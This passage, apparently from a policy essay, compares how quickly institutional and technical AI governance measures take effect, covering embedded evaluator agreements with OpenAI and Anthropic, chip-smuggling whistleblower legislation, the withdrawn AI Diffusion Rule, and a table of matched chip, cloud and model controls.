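OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, since October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
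| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and staff whom OpenAI has approved | A handful of models, selected safety tests and transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can use what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

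Some of these terms at least make the gaps visible. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will take no payment, report which access requests OpenAI refused, and give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

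Critics still think OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, points out that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that no standards exist for such work yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it falls short of the promise. Transluce itself denies that its access is "employee-like", which supports that judgement.

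### Bills in Congress

Employees can also report what they see without being asked. NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026) describes the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, under which BIS would pay people who report chip smuggling. BIS would run a secure website for reports and have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible one. If a report led to a fine, the whistleblower would get 10 to 30% of the money collected. Employers could not punish staff for reporting.

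The rewards for whistleblowers could be large. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people over a scheme that allegedly involved 750 servers worth about $170 million. If a company paid a fine of that size, the whistleblower would receive between $17 million and $51 million.

Senator Mike Rounds introduced the bill in April 2025. It spent 13 months in the banking committee, until the Senate took it up and passed it without objection on 20 May 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The House still had to approve it.

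Congress has also moved slowly on laws about AI models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's milder FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards.

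### A rule that disappeared

The diffusion framework that BIS issued in January 2025, also called the AI Diffusion Rule, did not last. It covered model weights and would also have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries in different tiers.

After companies and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would replace the rule instead of enforcing it. Morrison Foerster explains that this left exporters unsure which parts still applied, because some parts restated older guidance. When BIS rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, it dropped the control on weights but kept a few other parts, such as the worldwide reach of its controls on chips made abroad with American technology.

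The control on weights therefore existed as a rule for 22 months but was never enforced. A survey that counted only adopted rules would have recorded it as a success. A control built into chips would have been harder to withdraw, but that is an advantage only if the control is good. Built-in controls can also be removed, as happened when Congress banned the seat-belt interlock.

### The case for institutions, and whether they are too slow

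Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a broader case for institutions. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that people and organisations change more slowly than the technology, and that this will determine how fast society changes. For example, AI may help scientists find new drugs sooner, but clinical trials still take years.

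They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform. Having found that drug trials are the obstacle, they ask how to make testing faster and more efficient. The argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore favour many kinds of defence, above all resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. If they are right, controls on who can obtain chips or model weights will achieve less than supporters hope.

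The main objection is that institutions are too slow for AI. METR's warning about the models Anthropic had in July came 113 days later. If the lag Raschka measured in December held, an open-weight model could have caught up with the best public models by then. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect no earlier than mid-2028 even if Congress passed it now.

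But an institution that takes a long time to set up can work quickly afterwards. Once METR had staff inside Anthropic, it published its assessment of the company's October position by 5 November. Hardware controls can also be slow to take effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that controls built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to cover most advanced AI development, longer than any of the three state laws took.

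Much depends on whether slow organisations have to adopt AI before a particular danger can cause harm. A hospital that adopts AI has to train its staff and satisfy regulators, while an AI company that uses its own models to build better ones has to persuade far fewer people.

Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research alone. In their tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. But NPR says METR's November report is about Anthropic using AI to speed up model development significantly. AI can make researchers much faster without replacing them, so both can be true. The objection about speed is therefore strong for oversight of the leading AI companies, where the pace of work is already rising, and much weaker for oversight of hospitals or schools.

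### The three matched pairs, side by side

Any comparison of speed depends on how one counts. The table below follows these rules:

- **Start.** The clock starts at the first public proposal, so drafting time counts. The Commerce Department's rule on remote access took effect three days after filing, but the House had voted for a similar bill by January 2026. The wait was therefore at least ten months.
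- **In force or shipped.** A law must bind somebody, or customers must be able to get the product. A promise doesn't count.
- **Share covered.** This is a share of the chips, customers or models that the control is meant to reach, and not of companies or countries.
- **Use and effect.** The table keeps these apart, as the four stages of spread do.
- **Failures.** Withdrawn measures stay in the table.

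| Measure | Proposed | In force or shipped | Share covered | Evidence of use | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips:** location check | May 2025 (Chip Security Act) | Not yet law; Nvidia made its own tool compulsory for some customers on 30 November 2026 | Unknown; some foreign cloud companies | Nvidia's requirement is only days old | None yet |
| **Chips:** on-site audit | Before the AI chip controls of 2022 | Already in force | Unknown, probably small | Over 1,400 checks on goods of all kinds in fiscal 2024 | Nobody has measured it |
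| **Cloud and API:** automated account checks | No public proposal | April 2025 (OpenAI's identity check) | Organisations that want certain OpenAI models | OpenAI asks for identity documents before giving access | Nobody has measured it |
| **Cloud and API:** licence for remote access | By January 2026 | 19 November 2026 | Unknown; large data centres that serve Chinese companies | None yet; existing operators have until February 2027 | None yet |
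| **Models:** filtered training data | No public proposal | 23 October 2026 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Every copy of one model | The filter shaped every copy | 81% on a hacking test, against 90.5% without the filter; effect on misuse unknown |
| **Models:** export control on weights | January 2025 | Never enforced | None in practice | None | None |

The rule about drafting time is fairer to laws than to companies' products, because legislators draft in public, while nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the company spent planning its identity check. The two cloud measures are also hard to compare, because OpenAI's check covers people who use its models and the licence covers companies that rent chips.

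The table shows which measures started sooner, but not which reached further or did more good, because most of the shares are unknown and only one row has a measured effect, which is on a test score.

### Why three pairs cannot settle the cause

The built-in mechanism came into use first in two of the three pairs, those for cloud services and models. If a coin toss had decided each pair, the built-in mechanism would have come first in at least two of them half the time, and in all three one time in eight. Even if it came first in every pair, there would need to be at least five pairs for the probability of that happening by chance to fall below 5%.

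More pairs like these would not help much, because they differ in more than the kind of control. The quick built-in mechanisms were decisions by a single company about its own product, while the institutional rules came from governments and bound other people. The contrast looks different when the same sort of body makes the decision:

- **Companies, acting voluntarily.** Nvidia took about a year to go from an optional location tool to a compulsory one. OpenAI took nine weeks to go from Altman's promise to agreements with four outside evaluators, although on weaker terms than he had promised.
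- **Legislatures.** The Chip Security Act had been before Congress for nearly 19 months by early December 2026 and was not yet law. California took 23 months to get from the introduction of SB 1047, in February 2024, to a narrower law in force.

These four examples suggest that speed depends more on how many people have to agree than on whether the control is technical. That would fit Weinberg's argument about decisions, but not his assumption that technology is what reduces their number. Four examples are too few to prove this, though, and someone else might have chosen four that pointed the other way.

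The two measures in a pair can also affect each other. For example, the prospect of a law seems to have hastened Nvidia's requirement. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic invited evaluators while politicians were calling for stricter rules. In a simple comparison, whichever measure came first gets the credit, even if the threat of the other prompted it.

The Chip Security Act could provide a much better test if it passes in roughly its June form, which allows either audits or location checks. If the Commerce Department assigned one or the other at random to a few hundred similar data centres, the law, the problem and the people in charge would be the same for both groups. Researchers could then compare how long each control took to start, how many chips it covered and how many diverted chips it found.
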